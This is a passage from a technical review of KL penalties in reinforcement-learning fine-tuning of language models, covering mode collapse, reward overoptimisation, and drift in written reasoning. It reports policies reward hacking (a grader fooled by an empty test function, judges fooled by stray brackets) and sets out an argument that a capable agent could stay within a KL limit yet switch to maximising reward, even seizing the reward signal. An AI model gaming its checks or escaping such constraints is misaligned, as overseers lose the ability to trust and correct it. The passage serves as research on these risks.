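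*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this with five possible answers, of which only the first three are right. The starting model gives the five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The filtered model, which keeps only the right answers and rescales their probabilities, gives 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. Two imperfect policies are then compared. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers in their original proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the regularised objective. Lowering β brings the ideal target closer to the filtered model, but it can move a network with limited capacity further from the filtered model.

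Dymetman disagrees with GX-Chen and colleagues partly about how flexible a language model is. A large network can represent almost any distribution over the answers to one simple prompt. But to match the filtered model on every prompt, it would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on every problem. Dymetman's assumption that the network is limited therefore seems more realistic for hard problems.

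Kruszewski and colleagues tested their view by training a seven-billion-parameter theorem-proving model from DeepSeek on about 10,000 problems in the proof checker Lean. Their method, α-DPG, trains the model to match the filtered model, using a divergence that ranges from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. On 200 new problems, GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the untrained model, but the untrained model overtook it at 16 samples. For one problem, all 16 of GRPO's samples were identical. With α = 0.25, α-DPG had the best pass@256 of all the methods and still improved pass@1. With α close to 1, it was about as accurate as GRPO and, like GRPO, lost much of its coverage.

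These results show that the choice of divergence matters in practice, but not that the regularised optimum is harmless, because the GRPO run had no KL penalty and so no regularised optimum. A GRPO run with β = 0.1 avoided most of the loss in coverage, but its pass@1 improved less.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, gives each answer in a group a target share proportional to the exponential of its reward. It then adds the squared difference between these targets and the policy's own shares to GRPO's loss. They chose squared error instead of forward KL because the gradient of forward KL can become extremely large when the policy has almost abandoned a good answer.

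DMPO calculates the policy's shares from the average log probability per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. This makes the constraint weaker than it looks. If two 400-token answers have averages of −0.2 and −0.4, their shares differ by a factor of only 1.2, while their actual probabilities differ by a factor of more than 10³⁴.

### The case against expected return

A third explanation is that maximising average reward itself causes collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes the collapse to the feedback loop that makes B pull away from C when a policy trains on reward alone, and concludes that entropy bonuses and KL penalties only soften it. But the paper's theorem covers training without regularisation, and with either term the exact optimum keeps a finite ratio between B and C (1 to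 1 or 3 to 1).

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's frequency in the sampled group. Suppose a group of eight samples contains A five times, B twice and C once, and that B and C each have a reward of 1. B makes up a quarter of the group, so each B sample's reward becomes 4, while the single C sample's reward becomes 8. B and C therefore receive the same total reward. Without a KL penalty, training can converge to a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward.

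This prevents collapse but still lets the policy give mediocre answers often. If one answer is worth 1 and a hundred others are worth 0.1 each, the policy gives the best one only 9% of the time. The method also needs a way to tell whether two texts count as the same answer. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method's frequency estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes.

### MARA

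GX-Chen and colleagues keep the regularised objective and change the rewards so that its optimum is broader. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works as follows:

1. Sample a batch of answers and calculate their rewards.
2. Choose a threshold. Answers that reach it count as good.
3. Among the good answers, pick the one with the highest probability under the reference. This is the anchor, z.
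4. Replace the reward of each good answer a with r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(a) ), and leave all other rewards unchanged.
5. Update the policy as usual, with the KL penalty.

The extra reward exactly cancels the reference's unequal weighting of good answers. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the anchor is B and C's reward rises from 1 to 1.11, so the optimum gives B and C half the probability each.

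MARA needs no separate measure of diversity, but it discards the starting model's bias towards clear solutions over garbled ones, which a KL penalty normally preserves. At MARA's exact optimum, every text above the threshold is equally likely, and far more of these texts are garbled than clear. Training may never get close to this optimum, because a real policy rarely samples garbled texts. A reward that also measures clarity would reduce the risk of garbled solutions.

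### What the remedies achieved

The table compares each method with GRPO.

| Method | Model and task | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARA with forward KL | Qwen3-1.7B, open-ended chat | score from a second reward model: 1.60 against 1.32 | distinct kinds of answer: 4.62 against 3.96 |
| Inverse probability scaling | language model, reconstructing 3D shapes from a top view | only valid solutions count towards diversity | share of all valid solutions found: 90.0% against 31.6% |
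| DMPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hard optimisation problems | quality relative to a standard solver: 43.9% against 40.1% | no direct measure; entropy was lower |

With reverse KL, MARA scored 1.45 for quality and 4.14 for distinct answers, the latter only slightly above GRPO's 3.96, with standard errors of about 0.25. The untrained model had the highest semantic diversity, at 0.220, compared with 0.186 to 0.193 for the trained models. MARA therefore increased some kinds of variety but did not restore semantic diversity.

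Inverse probability scaling increased coverage the most. In a task about genetic interactions, it found 60.7% of valid solutions, compared with GRPO's 9.5%. In a third task, on causal graphs, it found between 17.6% and 43.9%, depending on the group size and a limit on the scaling, while GRPO found 16.0%.

The better solutions in the DMPO results are only indirect evidence of greater variety, because a policy could find better solutions more reliably and still give the same one every time.

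MARA and inverse probability scaling were both tried on molecule design, with the same baseline algorithm, REINVENT. In one task, MARA raised the number of high-scoring molecules from 1,614 to 1,796, and inverse probability scaling raised it from 418 to 1,580. The baseline counts differ so much that these figures don't show which method is better.

### Diversity collapse in image generation

Image generators trained with reinforcement learning often produce the same kind of subject in the same composition. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, attribute this to both the objective and the training process. If a single image has the highest reward, the regularised optimum narrows to that image as β approaches zero. That condition is realistic when a neural network scores the images, because exact ties are unlikely. During training, the KL penalty acts only on images that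 the policy still generates, so it can't bring back a style that has disappeared.

The DRIFT method makes three changes. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which removes outliers. It adds noise to the model's representation of the prompt, and it rewards images for differing from others in their group. At equal reward, DRIFT's images were 4% to 81% more diverse than those of competing methods.

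Over a whole generation, the diversity reward adds up to a bonus for the diversity of the final image, so it changes which images score highest, although the paper argues that it leaves the best policy unchanged. This change may well be part of why the reward works.

### Telling a narrow target from collapse during training

An experimenter can use the ratio formula as a direct test by taking pairs of answers that earn the same reward and comparing each pair's probability ratio under the reference and trained policies. At the regularised optimum, the two ratios are equal. If the trained policy's ratios are much more extreme, it has become narrower than its target. For answers with different rewards, the log ratio should have changed by the reward difference divided by β. The test works even for answers that the policy no longer gives, because a language model assigns a probability to any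 text.

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments appears to fail this test. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the untrained model preferred, but sometimes 2. The target keeps the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the runs that ended on 2 can't have reached it. Many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often, perhaps because the extra reward for the rarer answer also counteracts the feedback loop during training.

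Repeating a run with different random seeds also helps show whether the objective caused the collapse. A regularised objective has only one optimum, so if that optimum is narrow, every run should end up favouring the same answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) trained a small policy that initially gave three right answers equal probability. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, the policy collapsed onto one of them, and which one depended on chance. Without a penalty, all policies that give only right answers earn the same reward, so the reward can't explain which answer the policy settled on. The paper's method adds a penalty for uneven probabilities among right answers, and it raised pass@64 on the 2024 AIME by up to ten percentage points.

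Neither test fully separates a poor training process from a network that can't represent the target. Kruszewski and colleagues propose, but did not run, an experiment in which α starts close to forward KL and gradually moves towards reverse KL. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained near reverse KL throughout, the training process matters. If both end up equally narrow, the more likely reason is that this is the best compromise the network can represent.

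## Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking and drift in language?

A KL penalty can reduce reward hacking, where a policy scores highly on the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted, but doesn't reliably prevent it. In RLHF, the reward model is usually trained on answers from the starting model or one like it. Its scores should be most accurate for answers similar to those, so a policy that stays near the starting model should encounter fewer errors it can exploit. How well the penalty works depends on how large the reward model's errors can be and which answers they affect.

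### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from its initial version. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

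The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

```
best-of-n sampling:      gold reward = d · ( a − b · d )
reinforcement learning:  gold reward = d · ( a − b · log d )
```

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. According to the second formula, the gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

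Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance but didn't change the gold reward at that distance. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results.

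Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, where true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain in true reward is at most

```
σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

Raising the limit on KL divergence, K, above about log(pM) brings no more guaranteed gain and risks overoptimisation, where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore justify raising K by only about 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural).

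Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training policies, so the test leaves out the effects of training.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the measured reward as true utility plus an error. Their results depend on how quickly the chance of an error above t falls as t grows. It falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

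Suppose the reference gives a useless output with probability 0.000001, and a fault in the reward model gives that output a reward of 10,000. Raising its probability to 0.01 costs

```
0.01 · log( 0.01 / 0.000001 ) + 0.99 · log( 0.99 / 0.999999 )  ≈  0.08 nats
```

and raises the average measured reward by about 100. At β = 1, the penalty subtracts only 0.08 from that gain. True utility falls slightly, because 1% of answers are now useless.

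The proof repeats this step with larger and rarer rewards. For a threshold t, the policy raises the chance of a reward above t to 100/t, so the average reward rises by roughly 100 or more. The table shows the policy's KL divergence from two reference policies. Under the heavy-tailed one, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t^1.5, and under the light-tailed one it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
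|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 100 |

If the reward has a heavy tail, the KL penalty approaches zero while the gain in reward remains, and the same is true for any target above 100. The regularised objective then has no maximum at any β, because the constant Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite. Measured reward can grow without limit while true utility stays at the reference policy's level.

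Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues proved that if utility and error are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit. The optimum weights each answer by exp((V + X)/β), where V is utility, X is error and β is the strength of the penalty, so lowering β shifts weight towards answers with high utility as well as those with high error. If both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the optimum at β = 0.5 raises average measured reward by 4, 2 of which is true utility.

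The assumption of independence is essential. Suppose the reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly, but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the very highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why the gold rewards fell in Gao's experiments.

They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. For the larger reward model, the result was less clear on random strings of tokens. A search for strings with unusually high rewards found one that scored only about 1.9 above average and that the Llama model was extremely unlikely to produce. Producing this string 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward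 by about 0.02.

This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. The search also measured total reward, so it gives only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Developers can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward, although a cap may misrepresent what they want.

Another option is a penalty that grows faster than KL, such as the chi-squared divergence, Σ π(a)²/π_ref(a) − 1, which is about 100 for the change with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) recommends it because it limits how much less accurate a reward model can become under the new policy. By a standard inequality, the average error can change by at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the error's variance under the reference policy. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), chi-squared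 penalties often beat KL penalties across five environments. But the guarantee requires the error to have finite variance, and in the table's heavy-tailed example it does not. The chi-squared divergence in that example also falls, from 100 to 10 to 1.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

In RLVR, rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so a tiny change in the policy can't raise the average reward by 100. But the program that checks answers can still accept wrong ones. Suppose it accepts answer C in the three-answer example, even though C is wrong. At the regularised optimum, C still makes up a quarter of accepted answers at every β, but its share of all answers rises.

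Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, used this constant share as a baseline for real training. They trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one chosen wrong answer per problem. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training without a KL penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56% between runs. The network shares its parameters across problems, so when the checker rejects an answer to one problem, training also makes that answer less likely on the others.

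A KL penalty can also keep a policy from discovering an exploit. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose grader accepted any solution that defined its own empty test function. The untrained model never used this exploit in tests. With the system prompt used in training, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
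| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the hacking but prevented most of the improvement. The last method trains under one prompt and penalises divergence under another, which restricts the policy less as it learns the task. Accuracy varied by two to six points between runs, so the differences in accuracy are much less certain than the difference in hacking.

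Developers can act directly on exploits they can detect. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), subtracting reward for detected hacks and removing hacks from the earlier fine-tuning data both reduced hacking while preserving performance on the real task.

### Flat regions of the reward

Training can favour regions where the measured reward is more likely to be accurate, instead of keeping the policy near its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that hacks often occur at sharp peaks of the measured reward. For example, if adding stray brackets to a wrong answer makes its score jump, the jump is probably an error, because the answer's quality has hardly changed.

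Gradient regularisation penalises steepness by maximising

```
E[ r(a) ] − γ · ‖∇θ E[ r(a) ]‖²
```

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate its effect, the program calculates the policy gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again. The difference shows how quickly the slope is changing.

The paper proves a link between flatness and accuracy, assuming that similar answers have similar true rewards. The proof also assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is consistently wrong.

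The experiments compared this method against a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. The first two rows of the table give the share of answers that a GPT-4.1 model preferred to reference answers, and the other rows give accuracy on school mathematics.

| Task and model size | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
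| Following instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, program as checker, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is strong evidence that a KL penalty can help. Without a penalty, accuracy collapsed while the policy learned to get high scores from the judge. In similar runs with the smaller model, the policy got them by adding extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty, but the mathematics comparison favours it somewhat, because the researchers tried two learning rates for it and did not tune the KL penalty.

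They also tested why resetting the reference helps. In theory, k fully trained stages with resets lead to the same policy as a fixed reference with a penalty of β/k, so resets should be no better than a weaker penalty. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed penalty and 78.1% with resets. Lowering β to β/k in stage k did better than a fixed β, but not as well as resets.

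The two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a higher gold reward. So the path taken during training affects how much hacking occurs, contrary to what Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result might suggest. The paper attributes the higher gold reward to flatness, since the gradient, the sharpness of the reward and the reward model's error all fell towards the end of each stage. But resets made no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same task, and on the instruction-following task they did worse than an ordinary KL penalty for the two larger models.

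### Drift in written reasoning

RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so the working that a reasoning model writes first can become hard for people to read and monitor. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines language drift as the forward KL divergence from human language to the model, covering both the working and the answer. It proves that RLVR without a penalty allows unlimited drift, while drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit.

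They also proved that any limit on drift also limits expected reward, so a looser limit can always allow a higher reward. The best policy always gives the answer most likely to be right. In human language, every possible answer has some probability, so the forward KL divergence from human language to that policy is infinite. Any policy within a finite limit therefore earns less than the best one, and mixing in a little of the best policy raises its reward.

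The proof assumes finite text lengths, a reward that depends only on the final answer, and a human distribution that gives every text a non-zero probability. It does not require the working to change. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and give one particular wrong answer otherwise. A model could write the same working as people but give the right answer more often. Its drift would grow without bound as its accuracy approached 100%, but capping the drift at 1 nat would still allow an error rate as low as about two in a million.

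So the theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that readable reasoning has a substantial downside. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steep the trade-off is in practice. They argue that changing only the answers still counts as drift, because a wrong argument followed by a right answer must have taken on a new meaning.

The result also depends on the direction of the divergence. In this example, a policy that always answers correctly has a reverse KL divergence (the usual penalty) of only about 0.1 from the reference. A finite limit on reverse KL can therefore allow perfect accuracy, as long as the reference sometimes answers correctly.

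Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school mathematics, using DAPO or supervised fine-tuning with five random seeds each. To measure legibility, they cut the models' reasoning off at different points and had other small models predict the final answer without seeing the question. Reasoning from the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow after DAPO than after supervised fine-tuning, even at similar accuracy. Copies trained with different seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning. For the Qwen model, legibility to the outside models barely differed between the two training methods.

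Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas Llama and Gemma began below 10%. This is plausible, but with one dataset and only one model that already knew the task, other differences between the models could explain the result. The supervised models also learned from worked solutions, which would naturally make their reasoning easier to follow. The experiments did not test whether a KL penalty reduces drift or lowers accuracy. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1 as evidence of a trade-off, because encouraging it to keep to one language made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance.

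### Rare acts at a small KL divergence

KL divergence is an average, so a small value shows that a policy usually behaves like its reference. It does not rule out a large change in how often the policy does something rare, however serious. Suppose the reference deletes a user's files once in a billion answers, and the trained policy does so once in a thousand. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is 0.013 nats. Over a million answers, the expected number of deletions rises from 0.001 to 1,000.

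The penalty depends on how improbable an output was under the reference model, not on how harmful it is. As Gao and colleagues noted, a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Harmless changes can add much more, because even a slight change of writing style adds up over thousands of tokens.

A strict limit on KL divergence from the reference provides some protection, but perhaps less than it seems to. With a limit of 1 nat per answer, an act that the reference performs once in a billion answers could still appear in about 6% of the policy's answers. Averaging over prompts can hide even larger changes. A policy that always performs the act on one prompt in a thousand, and otherwise matches the reference, has an average divergence of about 0.02 nats. The same arithmetic applies when the reference imitates trusted people.

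## How does staying near a reference differ from being pulled toward desired behaviour?

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference, which leads to good behaviour only if the reference behaves well. The formula for the regularised optimum is the same for every reference, so the choice of reference determines which behaviour the penalty preserves.

Suppose that B is wrong in the three-answer example, but the checker accepts it. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives B half the time with an entropy bonus and 75% of the time with a KL penalty towards the starting model. If the reference is instead an expert who gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, the optimal policy gives B only 1% of the time. All three policies earn almost the full measured reward.

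The table compares the first two methods with a pull towards specified behaviour. For the entropy bonus, "zero penalty" refers to the equivalent KL penalty towards a uniform policy.

| | Entropy bonus | KL to the starting model | Pull towards specified behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must supply | a coefficient | a copy of the starting model | demonstrations, a trusted policy or verified solutions |
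| What a zero penalty certifies | the policy chooses at random | the policy matches the starting model on the prompts measured | the policy matches the examples, or a model learned from them |
| How it fails | bad actions become likelier along with good ones | bad habits survive, and rare good answers stay rare | the policy copies errors in the examples, or exploits errors in the learned model |

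Developers can also specify behaviour through the reward. Subtracting λ from the reward of every answer with an unwanted property has the same effect on the optimum as making those answers exp(λ/β) times rarer in the reference. At β = 0.1, subtracting 0.5 makes them about 150 times rarer relative to other answers.

### Traits that the reward doesn't target

A reward for correct answers can also change traits that have nothing to do with correctness, if those traits happen to be more common in correct answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. If s(a) scores how strongly an answer shows a trait, one update changes the trait's average level T by

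```
ΔT = Cov( ω(a), s(a) ),   with a sampled from the old policy
```

where ω(a) is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The equation holds exactly for any update, provided that an answer's score doesn't change. It accounts for changes between two versions of a model but doesn't predict future ones.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing a wrong hint had almost no effect on the answers.

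The reward did not require the model to copy the hints. A model that ignored them and did the arithmetic would have earned the full reward, whereas following a wrong hint earned nothing. Copying was probably easier for such a small model to learn than arithmetic, and it earned reward often enough to be reinforced.

A KL penalty towards the starting model limits this kind of change on each prompt, at least at the exact optimum. Suppose a trait appears in 18% of the starting model's answers to a prompt and in 30% of its correct answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, the trait appears in between 18% and 30% of answers at the regularised optimum. Training on reward alone has no such limit, because the feedback loop widens the gap between B and C. The KL limit doesn't apply to habits that spread between prompts through shared parameters, as hint copying did.

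In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features of a two-billion-parameter model during training on school mathematics, with a small KL penalty towards the initial policy. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, and most of the change came in the first three to five updates. The penalty did not stop this drift, but without a comparison run we can't tell how much the penalty slowed it.

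How often the starting model shows a behaviour also helps predict how training will change it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecasts this change from the product of the behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its average advantage under the reward. After fitting one constant to a single run, the developers could predict from initial measurements whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

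Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting an unwanted trait's score from the reward. That works only for traits developers have thought to measure. Demonstrations can convey many traits at once without anyone listing them.

### A reference learned from demonstrations

In behavioural cloning, a policy learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so there are often too few for the clone to perform well by itself. Many algorithms therefore continue with reinforcement learning that penalises KL divergence from the clone. The agent can then improve on the expert by trial and error without starting from nothing.

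This arrangement comes with a simple guarantee. The regularised optimum scores at least as well on the regularised objective as any other policy, including the expert's own. Therefore

```
reward of the optimum  ≥  reward of the expert − β · KL(expert‖clone)
```

Behavioural cloning minimises the KL divergence on the right. If this divergence is 0.5 nats over a whole task and β = 0.1, the optimal policy earns at most 0.05 less than the expert. The guarantee weakens in long tasks because errors at each step add up. An error of 0.01 nats per step becomes 10 nats over a thousand steps, and the possible shortfall at β = 0.1 rises to 1.

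The guarantee covers only the measured reward, and it assumes that training finds the optimum. Both limitations cause problems in practice.

### Overconfident clones

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that a common kind of clone can make training slow and unstable. For robot control, the clone is usually a neural network that outputs a bell curve over actions, with a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀ for each state. Cloning trains the network to fit the demonstrations but doesn't directly constrain its output in other states. In unfamiliar states, σ₀ should be large to reflect the uncertainty, but in the paper's experiments it shrank almost to zero there and kept shrinking as cloning continued.

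The KL divergence from a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the clone is

```
KL(π‖clone) = log(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − ½
```

Dividing by σ₀² makes the penalty very large when the clone's standard deviation, σ₀, is very small. The table shows this for a policy with σ = 0.1 whose mean is 0.5 away from the clone's. The last column is the slope of the clone's log probability at the policy's mean action, which enters the policy's gradient directly.

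| Clone's σ₀ | KL divergence | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | about 1,300 | 5,000 |

The penalty is therefore strongest in states where the clone was trained on the least data. If the agent reaches a state missing from the demonstrations, the penalty pushes it very strongly towards an action that may be arbitrary.

In an ablation on simulated robots, Rudner and colleagues found that the collapse in σ₀ made learning slow and unstable and led to worse final policies. Several standard ways of regularising the clone did not prevent the collapse. Setting a minimum for σ₀ stops the numbers from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards the clone's poor predictions in unfamiliar states. Replacing the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution reduced the problem but did not solve it.

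Their remedy is to clone the expert with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts by comparing a new state with the recorded ones. The standard deviation of its predictions is small near the demonstrations and grows with distance from them. The KL penalty is therefore strong near the demonstrations and weak elsewhere, where the reward can guide the agent. With this change, KL-regularised training clearly outperformed the best existing methods on a range of walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

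### Why a well-calibrated imitator may still be unsafe

The Gaussian process gives the agent more freedom in unfamiliar states. That helps if the reward is right. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that it's dangerous if the reward is wrong and the agent is very capable. According to them, a KL penalty towards an imitator can fail to control such an agent even if the imitator is ideal and the people it imitates are entirely trustworthy. The argument runs as follows:

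1. The reward is imperfect, and policies that earn nearly the maximum are dangerous. For example, an agent might get the most reward by seizing control of the reward signal.
2. A policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people imitated.
3. In a new situation, a good imitator must leave some probability on acts that those people would never perform, because its data can't rule them out.
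4. It leaves more probability on simple acts than on complicated ones, because it favours simple explanations of what people do.
5. "Maximise the reward" is a simple rule to describe, however hard it may be to carry out.
6. New situations never stop arising, so the agent can wait for one and then follow that rule at little cost in KL divergence.

An agent can stay close to the imitator but far from the people because KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose people never press a certain button, while the imitator and the agent each press it 0.5% of the time. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitator is 0.005. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do. This couldn't happen with an ordinary distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. Cloning makes KL(people‖imitator) small, which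 is enough for the guarantee about reward, but a guarantee about safety would need KL(agent‖people) to be small.

The formal result concerns an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The imitator considers every computer program that might describe the people's behaviour. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−length), so shorter programs count for more, and updates the weights as data arrives.

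For any program in the mixture, there is another that behaves identically until some event E and maximises reward from then on. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^Δ. Before E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. At least a share 2^(−Δ) of the mixture therefore always predicts that people will start maximising reward after E. A policy that does exactly this has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or Δ · log 2 nats, where

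```
Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d
```

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and U is the agent's utility function, which may be the sum of its rewards. The third term depends on v, the policy's target reward, and ξ, the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d is the length of the code that searches through possible actions.

If Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats over the agent's whole lifetime, however long. In an earlier example, harmless changes of wording gave a single 10,000-token answer a divergence of 500 nats. A lifetime limit that allowed two such answers, or 1,000 nats, would therefore also allow the switch to maximising reward. The failure Kwa and colleagues describe requires heavy-tailed errors in the reward, but this switch can happen even when total utility lies between 0 and 1.

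More training data hardly helps. As an agent's history grows, the simplest events will already have happened, so E has to be more complicated. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

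They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure, since other measures can do worse. If the reference policy imitates a person perfectly, a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would still let the agent do something 1% of the time that the person would never do, while a limit on KL divergence would rule that out.

### Evidence and objections

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument using Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, as the reference for an agent trained with reinforcement learning. The base model still gave simple behaviours some probability, and the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the claims that this leftover probability exists and can be exploited, but doesn't show that policies with near-maximal reward are simple in practice.

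The theorem is about a predictor that no computer can run. Neural networks may share its preference for simple explanations, and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has argued that this is why they generalise well. However, real imitators can also err in the opposite direction. The clones that Rudner and colleagues studied were nearly certain in the situations where an ideal Bayesian imitator would have been unsure.

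The theorem also shows only that a dangerous policy exists within the KL limit, and training might not find it. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of 2^(−1000), an agent that learns only from its own samples will never try it. An agent that can plan might work out that the switch would increase its reward without trying it first, and Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that can do this. The argument is therefore much more worrying for very capable future systems than for the models researchers have been able to test.

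The paper describes all leading language models of its time as KL-regularised towards a purely predictive base model. That description no longer fits the many RLVR recipes that omit the KL penalty. Dropping the penalty doesn't address the paper's argument, though, because it removes a restraint without making the reward more accurate.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference, which would change the rule behind the usual KL penalty from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". When this reference, an imitator of human behaviour, is unsure what a person would do, it asks for help instead of spreading probability over the possibilities.

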